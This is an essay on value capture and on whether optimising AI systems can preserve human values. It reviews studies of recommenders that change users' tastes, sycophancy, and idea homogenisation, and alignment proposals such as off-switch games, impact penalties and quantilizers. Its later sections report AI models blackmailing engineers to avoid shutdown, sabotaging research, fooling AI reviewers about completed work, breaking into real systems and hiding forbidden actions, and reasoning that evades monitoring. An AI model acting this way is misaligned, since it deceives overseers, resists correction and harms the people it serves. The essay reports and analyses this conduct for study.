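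One advantage of continued competition is that a mind with a single bizarre goal might not keep control forever. If competition stops shaping values, whoever holds power at that moment could keep their goals indefinitely, including any mistakes in them. If the musicians lived ordinary lifespans, the 500 years of work would also require about twenty generations to go without music so that their descendants could have it.

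## How measures already change what people want

The musicians who put off music for 500 years would still know what they were working for. People can lose sight of that even without a rival to outdo them or a machine operating on their brains. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a European holiday that a relative of Nguyen's took with two old friends, John and Shelley. She had looked forward to operas and long dinners. John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits to count their steps, turned down the opera because it involved too few steps and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily totals. They had a number for their steps but not for their friendship, and Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

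### Taking on a measure as one's own

Nguyen calls this value capture and gives three conditions for it. First, a person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or is still working them out. Second, their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of one of those values, usually simplified or numerical. Third, that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

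Plenty of people use a number without meeting the third condition. A woman who wants to feel better in her body may use 10,000 steps a day as a proxy, ask herself after three months whether she does feel better, and drop the target if she doesn't. But Nguyen has heard many people say they started this way and found years later that they had forgotten what the steps were for.

Capture can also leave a person's stated values intact. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth, yet judge each article by how many people cite it and write the next one accordingly. Nguyen calls this application capture. It is hard to notice because she would still describe her values the same way.

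His main case comes from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before US News & World Report began ranking American law schools, the schools had different missions, such as training corporate lawyers or serving poor communities nearby. Applicants often read about a school's mission, visited it and talked to people, which made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. The ranking depended mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment rate. A school that put its effort into anything else fell in the rankings and quickly lost donations and applicants, and most schools gave up their distinctive missions.

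Nguyen treats the schools and the applicants differently. A dean who chases the ranking to keep her school open may privately despise it, so her behaviour shows only that incentives work. According to Espeland and Sauder, most applicants seemed to care about the ranking itself. They assumed that the aim was to get into the best school and that the top-ranked school was the best. But Espeland and Sauder relied for this on applicants' online discussions, where it is hard to tell a student who has adopted the ranking as a personal standard from one who cares about it because employers read it.

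The same difficulty comes up when software manages people at work. In a 2022 study of ride-hailing drivers, Lindsey Cameron found that some made a game of getting good ratings from passengers, and others of earning the most money in the least time. But a driver with low ratings can lose access to the app, so pursuing good ratings may show only that he needs the job. If he still cared about his rating after he retired, that would be better evidence of capture.

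### Why the clear measure wins

Institutions have good reasons to want simple measures. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground. Hides were a fair way to reward soldiers, but only local people could say how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add up acres without knowing anything about the soil.

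Nobody has to adopt the official's measure as a personal value, but people do, partly because they tend to trust what they can take in easily. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe a claim in a legible typeface, and numbers are about as easy to take in as anything. A score is also a relief, because ordinary values conflict and it is hard to tell whether one has lived up to them. Someone who counts steps can see at the end of the day how well they did.

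Clear measures have a greater advantage when people have to justify themselves to others. Nguyen says it is hard to explain why rock climbing makes him feel wonderful and running never suited him. Anyone can understand a rank or a total. In a slightly fictionalised example from his own university, staff who want to defend the humanities agree to ask for 5% more posts and a more diverse faculty. He would have liked to ask for creative work too, but nobody could have tracked it from year to year. He calls this *value swamping*, in which a group's members choose the target themselves but lose whatever they can't count.

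### Borrowed values

Everybody's values come partly from outside, and a girl who learns to love music from her father isn't a victim. Nguyen raises this objection himself and accepts most of it. A friend taught him to hear what was good in jazz, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly what she did. He started from her view and altered it as he listened. When he took up climbing, he at first tried to master harder and harder climbs, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs and came home rested. A Fitbit wearer, however, can't change how the band counts, and if she invents her own measure, she loses the easy comparison with other people that attracted her to the band.

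Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's theory that people find out which goals suit them by living with them for a while and noticing whether they are interested or bored. Nguyen argues that a captured person stops adjusting her goals to that evidence, so she is likely to end up with values that fit her badly and a worse life.

Capture may also damage *autonomy*, a person's control over her own life, but this is less clear. In the preprint of *Value Capture*, Nguyen wrote that captured people outsource their continuing deliberation about exactly what they value, which is a central part of their autonomy. The published article relies on the argument about fit, and he admits in a footnote that he is most undecided about autonomy. People often buy a Fitbit because they want it to change them, and someone who now exercises after years of failing to do so seems more in control of her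 life. The best argument that capture harms her autonomy is that she agreed once to the whole package and has no say in the details, which Nguyen compares to accepting the licence agreement on a phone.

The argument about fit is also compatible with thinking that some standard values are worth having. Nguyen thinks it makes sense for everyone to pursue the same target for carbon emissions or vaccination, but much less sense for everyone to pursue the same idea of fitness or family life.

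In his 2026 book, *The Score*, Nguyen gives more weight to who controls the measure. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about the book, describes his love of games, whose scoring systems are as crude as any employer's. At a river he is bored within a minute, but when he is fly fishing he can concentrate for hours. He takes on a simple goal for the experience of pursuing it and can drop it when he goes home, whereas an employee who drops her targets may lose her job. This distinction makes his position easier to accept, because he no longer seems to be objecting to numbers themselves. He credits clear figures for arrests and closed cases with exposing corruption in New York's police, before officers learned to improve the figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes, though he admits he got this from a television drama, *The Wire*. He now lets students in one of his classes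 design their own grading system.

### Raising a score by changing the person

A Fitbit counts steps the same way whatever its owner comes to like. Many AI systems, by contrast, have an objective that depends on how people react, and they can affect those reactions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person who can be in different states of mind. Each state has its own *reward function*, a rule that scores the system's actions, and those actions can move the person from one state to another.

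Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video service chooses what a man watches each week to maximize the total of his weekly ratings. At first he would give 6 to a week of nature films and −3 to a week of angry political clips. One week of clips permanently changes his tastes, after which he gives clips 9 and nature films 2.

| Weeks | Total rating, nature films only | Total rating, clips only |
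| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | −3 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 30 | 33 |
| 52 | 312 | 456 |

Changing his tastes lowers the service's score by 9 points in the first week and raises it by 3 points in every later week. Over any period longer than four weeks, the service therefore scores higher by changing his tastes than by serving them. It can do this using only data in which people who sat through the clips gave higher, sincere ratings afterwards, without any concept of persuasion.

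Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a system can change a person but can't undo the change, and it could get a higher average rating afterwards than the best it could get without the change. If the system maximises the ratings people give at the time and plans far enough ahead, it will cause the change.

The man's two sets of tastes lead to opposite conclusions about this. By his original tastes, a year of clips is worth −156 and a year of nature films 312. By his new ones, the clips are worth 468 and the films 104. If the service judged everything by his tastes at the end, it would have reason to change him even if it planned only one week ahead. If it judged everything by his tastes at the start, it would show him nature films. But if he had already been a fan of clips when he joined, the same rule would lead the service to keep him one and try to win him back if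 his interest faded. Planning only a week ahead would protect him in this example, but it wouldn't protect him from clickbait, which pleases people at once and disappoints them later. YouTube explored longer planning partly for that reason.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious one allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system at all. If having no system counts as zero, a year of only clips fails. But a mix of two weeks of clips for every week of nature films would pass, because it scores exactly zero by the man's original tastes, and it would change him just as much. In another example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate beforehand and be glad of afterwards. The only policy that passes in that case is to do nothing.

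A ban on all influence would rule out good teaching. If the clips were piano practice, which a beginner rates at −3 and a pianist at 9, the same table would describe an excellent teacher. Carroll and colleagues accept that the mathematics doesn't distinguish the two cases. One difference is that many people try the piano and give it up, so a pianist's enthusiasm is some evidence that playing suits her.

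### Verdicts from a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. A filter removed clearly irrelevant conversations, and a Claude model then rated the rest for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

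Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked Claude whether a partner was manipulative and what they should do, and accepted its answers. Others had Claude write their romantic messages word for word.

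Signs of actual harm were rarer still. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users in the second group regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no case in which a user had taken on a value judgement that wasn't their own. This is the result most relevant to value capture, but it is weak evidence that capture isn't happening. The method could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed would see no reason to complain.

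Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average. Approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values. A developer who trained a model on immediate approval alone might therefore reward some things that users later regret, much as the video service does. More reassuringly, the researchers used 360 artificial prompts to test a scoring model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, and it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

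The share of rated conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. The study also doesn't compare these conversations with advice from humans, and a best friend may be just as quick to call someone's boyfriend toxic.

Experiments can separate a chatbot's effect on people from differences between those who choose to use one and those who don't. In a 2025 preprint, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Flattering answers made people surer that they were right, less willing to make amends, and keener to use the chatbot again. An essay from the Prindle Institute quotes the conclusion published in *Science*, that such flattery "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". These experiments are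 better evidence that AI can change what people want, at least briefly, though they don't show how long the effect lasts.

### Whether people become more alike

If millions of people take ideas from a few similar systems, their ideas might converge even if each person is pleased with the help. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 language models and collected 50 answers per request. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared time to a river.

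In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that 0.8 is a poor test. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, and 20% to 32% of pairs passed even when they expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study passed two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. In a new sample of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics the team tested, and they could get more variety by changing the prompt. Neither team collected answers from people, so nobody knows how many people would have made the same comparison.

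Experiments on people are more relevant. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reviews earlier ones, which found that AI help made readers rate individual stories as more creative but also made the stories more similar to one another. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested whether the timing of the help matters. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors without AI, with AI suggesting the metaphor, or with AI helping only to explain a metaphor they had already thought of. The table gives each metaphor's average similarity to the rest of its group, so lower numbers mean more variety.

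| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped explain the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became less varied when AI supplied the idea. When it helped only with the explanation, they stayed about as varied as they were without AI, though the explanations drifted towards a common style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites a similar result from Sourati and colleagues, who found in 880,000 texts that AI made the style more uniform but left the core content the same. However, Dong and Yakura's raters, who didn't know which writers had used AI, gave individuals higher marks when AI had supplied the idea. Each writer therefore has a reason to let AI supply the idea, even though this makes the group's metaphors less varied.

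At least some of the sameness in AI-assisted writing seems to come from what the person in charge chooses to reward. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half had an AI assistant. Half could win a bonus for originality, and the rest could win one for technical quality. Among people with the assistant, those offered the originality bonus wrote more varied pitches. The stories showed the same tendency, but it wasn't statistically significant. With the originality bonus, people kept using the assistant but copied less of its text. Their work was still less varied than that of people writing alone.

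All these trials measured what people wrote in a single sitting, and a person can use a borrowed metaphor without wanting anything new. Evidence about lasting habits is thinner. The Baffler cites a study by Michael Gerlich of more than 650 people, in which frequent users of AI tools tended to be weaker at critical thinking, especially if they were young. This may be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

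### Difficulty as part of the good

*Offloading Ourselves* (The New Atlantis, 2026) is the founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The council wants people to have a better answer to "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?" before they decide what to do about AI. The question is useful to ask about any effort that AI saves, because some effort helps make people who they are.

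In Developments Today's *The Friction We Need*, the researcher Zohar defines friction as "any difficulty encountered during goal pursuit". Zohar argues that staying with a problem helps a person form an idea, and that a system that does the whole task from one prompt may produce better work while the person learns less. Zohar and co-authors also count disagreement, compromise and not always getting one's way as part of human relationships.

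*From Transcendence to Dependence* (University of Cape Town, 2025) describes a woman writing an email to a colleague who has been hurtful. To write it herself, she has to imagine how he will take it and decide whether she wants to retaliate, make peace or demand justice. If a chatbot writes it for her, she may send a better email without deciding which of these she wants. Some of the Claude users who regretted their messages seem to have discovered what they wanted only after sending them.

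Difficulty isn't always valuable, since a shirt washed by machine is as good as one washed on a washboard. Effort matters when someone's attention is part of what makes a thing good, as it was when the daughter used to call her father at seven. Neither of them loses anything if her phone dials his number, but they do lose something if she relies on software to remember him.

People who welcome AI's help can answer that saved effort leaves more time for what matters. Cosmos Institute's *On the Noble Uses of AI* points out that calculators weakened mental arithmetic but freed mathematicians for harder problems, and that nobody wants to stop people from writing just because it weakens their memory. Sharma and colleagues similarly don't think that losing the ability to navigate by the stars makes people with GPS less empowered.

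This answer is convincing about drudgery. A daughter who spends less time shopping can spend more with her father. But by the same reasoning she could hand the visits to a machine too, so at some point she has to decide what the time is for, as the Prindle Institute essay also urges. The calculator is a less comforting precedent after a singularity, because mathematicians still had the harder problems to work on, and a machine that exceeded human intelligence could take over those too. People who wanted to keep thinking hard would then have to choose difficulty for its own sake, as chess players already do, even though computers have been beating the best of them for decades.

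### How far the evidence reaches

This research supports the claim that people can adopt a measure, or come to want something different, without being forced, and that they may like the process. But none of it involved a machine more intelligent than its users, and it provides very little evidence about whether such changes would become permanent. People in the camera trial finished in about twelve minutes and then went back to lives full of other influences. If one system ran a person's work, news and friendships for decades, she would have far fewer chances to notice that her tastes had changed, and the system would have much longer to benefit from changing them.

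More capable machines could also remove some of the pressure to use crude measures. Universities turn a student's work into a grade because an admissions officer can't read ten thousand detailed reports, but a machine could read them all. It could also give each person a goal that suited her and adjust it whenever she became bored or unhappy. That would answer Nguyen's complaint about values that don't fit. It would not resolve the worry about autonomy, which he left undecided, because her life might go very well by her own standards without her having worked out for herself what she wanted.

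## Whether an optimising system can be trusted to preserve human values

Suppose a town is considering putting one very capable system in charge of its care homes, buses and schools, and the builders promise that it will keep everything residents value. To rely on that promise, residents would need to believe that the system has an accurate idea of what they value, including things none of them thought to mention. They would also need to believe that it would act on that idea, and keep doing so as it became more powerful or met situations nobody had prepared it for. Since they might be wrong about any of this, they would need to be able to correct the system.

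A system can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. A good con man, for example, knows exactly what his victims value and uses that knowledge to cheat them. Most of the remedies researchers have proposed deal with one requirement at a time, and several work well in theory.

### Changing the objective along the way

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot drives whatever its objective omits down to the minimum. They also worked out when regular correction prevents this. In that part of the model, a human checks the state of the world at fixed intervals and can give the robot a new objective, keep the old one or switch the robot off.

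Being able to check on the robot and switch it off doesn't help a person who knows nothing about how it behaves. Before she first checks, it might make an enormous cut in something she left out of its objective, for a tiny gain in something she included. The only way to be sure of losing nothing is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which wastes no resources and cuts an omitted attribute only to use the freed resources on the attributes it is rewarded for.

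The human should then reward whatever currently gives her the most extra utility for the resources it uses. They call this an attribute's *sensitivity*, and define it as

(∂*U*/∂*s*) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*)

where *U* is utility, *C* is the use of resources and *s* is the level of the attribute. In the website example, utility is the sum of the four attributes and resource use is the sum of their squares, so the sensitivity of an attribute is 1/(2*s*). At the starting point (2, 2, 6, 6), revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.25, and diversity and well-being have one of about 0.083. Theorem 3 says that if she rewards the most sensitive attributes, and the robot raises its score without moving far from where it started, her true utility rises too.

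So the designers were right to reward revenue and engagement at first. The guarantee holds only until all four attributes reach 5, where their sensitivities are equal. If the designers check late and find revenue and engagement at 6 and diversity and well-being at 3.74, the second pair is now more sensitive, and rewarding it will bring the site back. An overshoot like this is always reversible in the model, but a real loss can be much harder to reverse, as when parents have stopped teaching their children a language.

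The robot also has to be slow. If it moves at a speed below *ε* and the human looks every *δ* units of time, it can travel almost *εδ* between inspections, and that distance has to be small enough to keep it within the region where the theorem holds. A robot that works a thousand times faster needs a thousand times as many inspections. People can't inspect that often, so they would have to have another machine do it, and they would have to trust that machine as well.

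Experience with AI reviewers has not been encouraging so far. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models whose write-ups convinced AI reviewers that the models had accomplished things they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. The theorem assumes that the human sees the true state of the world each time she looks, and that the robot does nothing to stop her from changing its objective.

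### A machine that is unsure what people want

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop anyone who tries to replace that objective, because it would then score worse on the present one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a way to avoid this in *Human Compatible* (2019). He would build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and treat people's behaviour as evidence. In the mathematical version, an *assistance game*, a person and a machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on.

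In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues used a game about an off switch to show why such a machine might accept correction. In a version with invented numbers, a care robot is considering moving a resident to a quieter room. It thinks the move has a 60% chance of making him better off by 10 and a 40% chance of making him worse off by 10. Moving him without asking is worth 2 on average, and not moving him is worth 0. If he knows whether the move would be good for him, he will agree only when it is, so asking first is worth 6 on average.

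The robot therefore gains by letting him stop it. But people make mistakes, and if he gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth only 6 − 10*e*. Asking is then better than going ahead without him only if *e* is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong about the move. As the robot learns more about him, that chance shrinks. Once it is 99% sure that the move would make him better off, it has a reason to ask only if he answers such questions wrongly less than 1% of the time.

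This is a problem when the robot's confidence is unjustified. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that this can happen when designers give a machine a mistaken picture of what people might want. Suppose the resident enjoys a daily argument with the man across the corridor, but the robot's list of possible preferences doesn't include this. However long the robot watches, it will explain the arguments in some other way, and it may become certain that the resident wants peace and quiet. It would then dismiss the resident's objections as errors.

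A person may want a robot to ask what they prefer even when it already knows the answer. A robot that understood this would keep asking, but only because its designers had allowed for the possibility that people value making their own decisions as well as getting good ones.

### Leaving everything else alone

Another approach is to penalise a machine for changing anything it has no instructions to change. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if the robot keeps every unlisted attribute unchanged, any gain in its score is also a gain for the human. On the website, diversity and well-being stay at 6, revenue and engagement rise to 3.74, and the robot stops there with a utility of 19.48. It does no harm, but it falls short of the maximum of 20, which would require giving up a little diversity and well-being.

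Combining the penalty with regular updates reaches the maximum. In each round the human lists only two attributes, the most and least sensitive, and the robot finds the best balance between them while leaving the others unchanged.

| Round | Attributes the robot may change | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
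| 1 | Revenue and well-being | 5.48 | 2 | 6 | 5.48 | 18.95 |
| 2 | Engagement and diversity | 5.48 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.90 |
| 3 | Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.95 |
| 4 | Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The robot never needs a complete list of what people value, as long as the human knows in every round which of her values is most neglected. That may be hard for her to know, since the designers started with revenue and engagement because well-being was so hard to measure.

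It is also difficult to make a machine leave alone things nobody has listed. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested in 2017 that it should compare the world with how it would probably have been if the machine had never existed, and avoid large differences. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind tried penalising an agent for making situations harder to reach, and found that its behaviour depended heavily on what they compared its effects with. In one of their small simulated worlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. An agent penalised for departing from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt before anyone can eat it. In another, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty is based on what would have happened had the agent done nothing, an unbroken vase counts as a side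 effect, so the agent collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

A machine like this might also withhold a cure for dementia, because a cure would change pensions, inheritance and thousands of marriages. And it would do nothing about a loss of values already under way for other reasons, such as price competition among care homes.

### Settling for a good score

Much of the danger in an incomplete objective comes from searching for the highest score. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a milder optimiser called a *quantilizer*. It takes a set of mostly safe actions, such as those a competent person might take, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*.

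Suppose ordinary managers might draw up any of 10,000 timetables for a care home, all equally likely. The timetables range evenly from 2 to 5 meals an hour. The ten fastest rush residents so badly that some choke.

| How the system chooses | Timetables it chooses from | Average meals per hour | Chance of a dangerous timetable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies an ordinary manager | 10,000 | 3.5 | 0.1% |
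| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 1,000 | 4.85 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 100 | 4.99 | 10% |
| Maximiser | 1 | 5 | 100% |

With *q* at 0.1, the home gets 90% of the possible improvement over an ordinary manager and has a 1% risk of a dangerous timetable. Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is never more than 1/*q* times the expected harm from choosing at random among the original actions, because it never makes any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as that random choice would. This limit applies to any kind of harm, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why.

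The protection applies to each choice separately, so the overall risk grows with use. If the home draws a new timetable every morning with *q* at 0.1, it will more likely than not draw a dangerous one within 69 days. A home that quantilizes would also lose customers to one that maximises, if families choose on price.

The proof is also much better suited to rare disasters than to the kind of loss this fear is about. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 timetables leave no time for conversation, and they are the 3,000 fastest. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 would then always choose one of them. Taylor's limit on the risk would still hold, but it would be 300%, which rules nothing out. If ordinary managers are already squeezing out something people value, a system that starts from what they do will squeeze it out faster.

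### Rules the system may not break

Designers can also rule out certain actions whatever their score. Anthropic gives its Claude models a list of hard constraints, including never to provide significant help with a bioweapons attack. Rules like this suit actions that are easy to recognise and almost never acceptable. A system can always obey them by refusing to act.

Prohibitions alone cannot protect friendship and self-direction, because nobody can keep a friendship going just by refusing to do things. A rule could instead require a result, such as twenty minutes of conversation a day, but an optimiser will look for the easiest thing that counts as conversation. Somebody also has to decide what happens when two rules conflict. Williamson's humanoids always put guarding people from harm before obeying them.

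### Models that have read about friendship

All these remedies are meant to make up for designers' inability to say what people value. Language models have made that problem look much smaller. Beren Millidge points out that people learn abstract values such as kindness, duty and justice mostly through language and culture, so these values have to be present in the text that models learn from. He thinks this makes alignment much easier than if designers had to copy people's inborn drives, which would require studying the brain's reward system.

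Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, argued in 2023 that GPT-4 could judge ordinary moral situations about as well as most people, and that developers could use such judgements to score the results of a plan. He thought that anyone who had expected it to be very hard to give a machine a usable description of human values should admit that this part of the problem had turned out to be easier.

Yudkowsky and others at his institute replied that they had always expected an intelligent machine to know what people value, and that the difficulty was getting it to want those things. A historian can explain the rules of duelling without wanting to fight. Barnett answered that he hadn't claimed models would care about human values, only that people could now give a machine an accurate description of them, which used to be impossible. He seems right about that, and it's a real advance, because training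 needs some description to aim at. But a description good enough to train on can still be a bad thing to maximise, as the image classifier was.

An Anthropic study found the gap between knowing a value and holding it in an actual model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained models on documents about Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. The models then gave different answers when researchers asked "what does Claude think" and when they asked "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. However, models that remembered more of the constitution also behaved better when tempted, so the knowledge wasn't inert. (Some of those models had simply read more documents, which may have improved both.)

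### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. To try to fix this, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

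| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model discussing its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the training shown in the last row, the model gave careful advice to a user who had a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting round some oversight. Although the model never faced the temptation itself, this training worked as well as 28 times as much training on near copies of the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and when the researchers left that step out, misbehaviour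 was 19%.

The advice also improved the model's behaviour on a separate, broader set of automated audits, where practising on near copies of the test had not helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of the documents lasted through further training by trial and error, but that training was aimed at harmlessness, so it is a less severe test than training that rewards a model only for finishing its tasks.

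*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weaker evidence than later models' scores because it was trained on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 was also trained on similar scenarios and had a blackmail rate near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

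This is the best available evidence that training can give a model something like a principle that it applies to cases it hasn't seen. The results in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* are less encouraging. A model that read documents about misaligned AI partway through its training behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and agents, it made little difference whether the model had read about good AIs or bad ones. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so neither result refutes the other, but together they suggest that success depends on details nobody fully understands.

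In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation. They trained two models on different documents about the values the models were supposed to have, then gave both identical training in how to behave. The two could still end up with different values. Good examples therefore don't determine what a model will care about, just as Alice's assistant couldn't tell from her choice of vegetables whether she liked them. Two models may behave identically in every situation their developers check and then behave differently in the next one.

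In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a gloomier account than Kutasov had in May. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), he writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

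In some of the attacks, Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that summer. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and in three of the incidents a mistake in the test set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". This is a small example of systems putting a task ahead of the purposes it was supposed to serve, even though the models had learned a great deal about ethics.

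### Whether people could tell

People can correct a system only if they notice that something is wrong. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. His team now prioritises methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. If those methods work, they could reveal a motive that a model never puts into words. Someone who read only the reasoning of Google's model, which did not mention its shortcuts, would have missed such a motive.

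*Returning to ARC*, a post about alignment research, warns that methods for preventing malicious behaviour will probably fail once people can't recognise such behaviour even when somebody points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, but many of the methods could fail at about the same time because they all rely on human judgement.

People may find a gradual loss of values even harder to recognise than malice, since each step can look like good service. HumanAgencyBench, a test that Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, is one of the few attempts to measure whether assistants leave people in charge of their own lives. It uses language models to simulate users and grade the answers. It covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social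 boundaries.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that AI assistants gave low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers. More capable models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. All the models tested are now out of date, and the users were simulated, so the test measures how assistants answer but not whether a person would become dependent on one after a year. The results do show that a model may support agency in one way and undermine it in another, for example by leaving a decision to the user while trying to change the values the user will base it on.

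Sometimes a friend ought to question a person's priorities. If a man says that he values his work above his children and asks for help with a timetable that never includes them, many people would think less of an assistant that drew it up without comment. The developers have had to take a view about which values deserve support in order to decide when an assistant should speak up.

### What the developers say they want to keep

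Anthropic and OpenAI both aim to build AI that does more than optimise what is easy to measure. In the preface to *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic hopes that people who create AI can help it "embody the best in humanity". The document also asks Claude to respect people's choices, including ones it would not make itself, and to avoid damaging the institutions through which societies argue and govern themselves. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, commits the company to human control over how AI is used and rules out using its models to undermine human autonomy.

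Anthropic also admits in the preface that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to the document. The document doesn't try to list everything that matters. An earlier Anthropic study of 700,000 conversations identified more than 3,000 distinct values in Claude's answers. *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compresses these into four scales, such as one from emotional warmth to rigour, to compare how different models answer questions with no universally right answer. Anthropic says it prefers to cultivate good judgement because no document could anticipate every value that comes up. That is a sensible response to the problem of an incomplete list, but it makes the preservation of human values depend on Claude's judgement.

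Anthropic has hedged against bad judgement on Claude's part by asking it to put safety ahead of its other ethical values. Safety here mainly means not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct Claude. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes the constitution's explanation: "we worry that our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail". Some researchers would go further and train models only to follow instructions, since a model with its own long-term goals for the world may decide it must resist correction for the greater good. But a model that only follows instructions would protect human values only as well as the people instructing it do.

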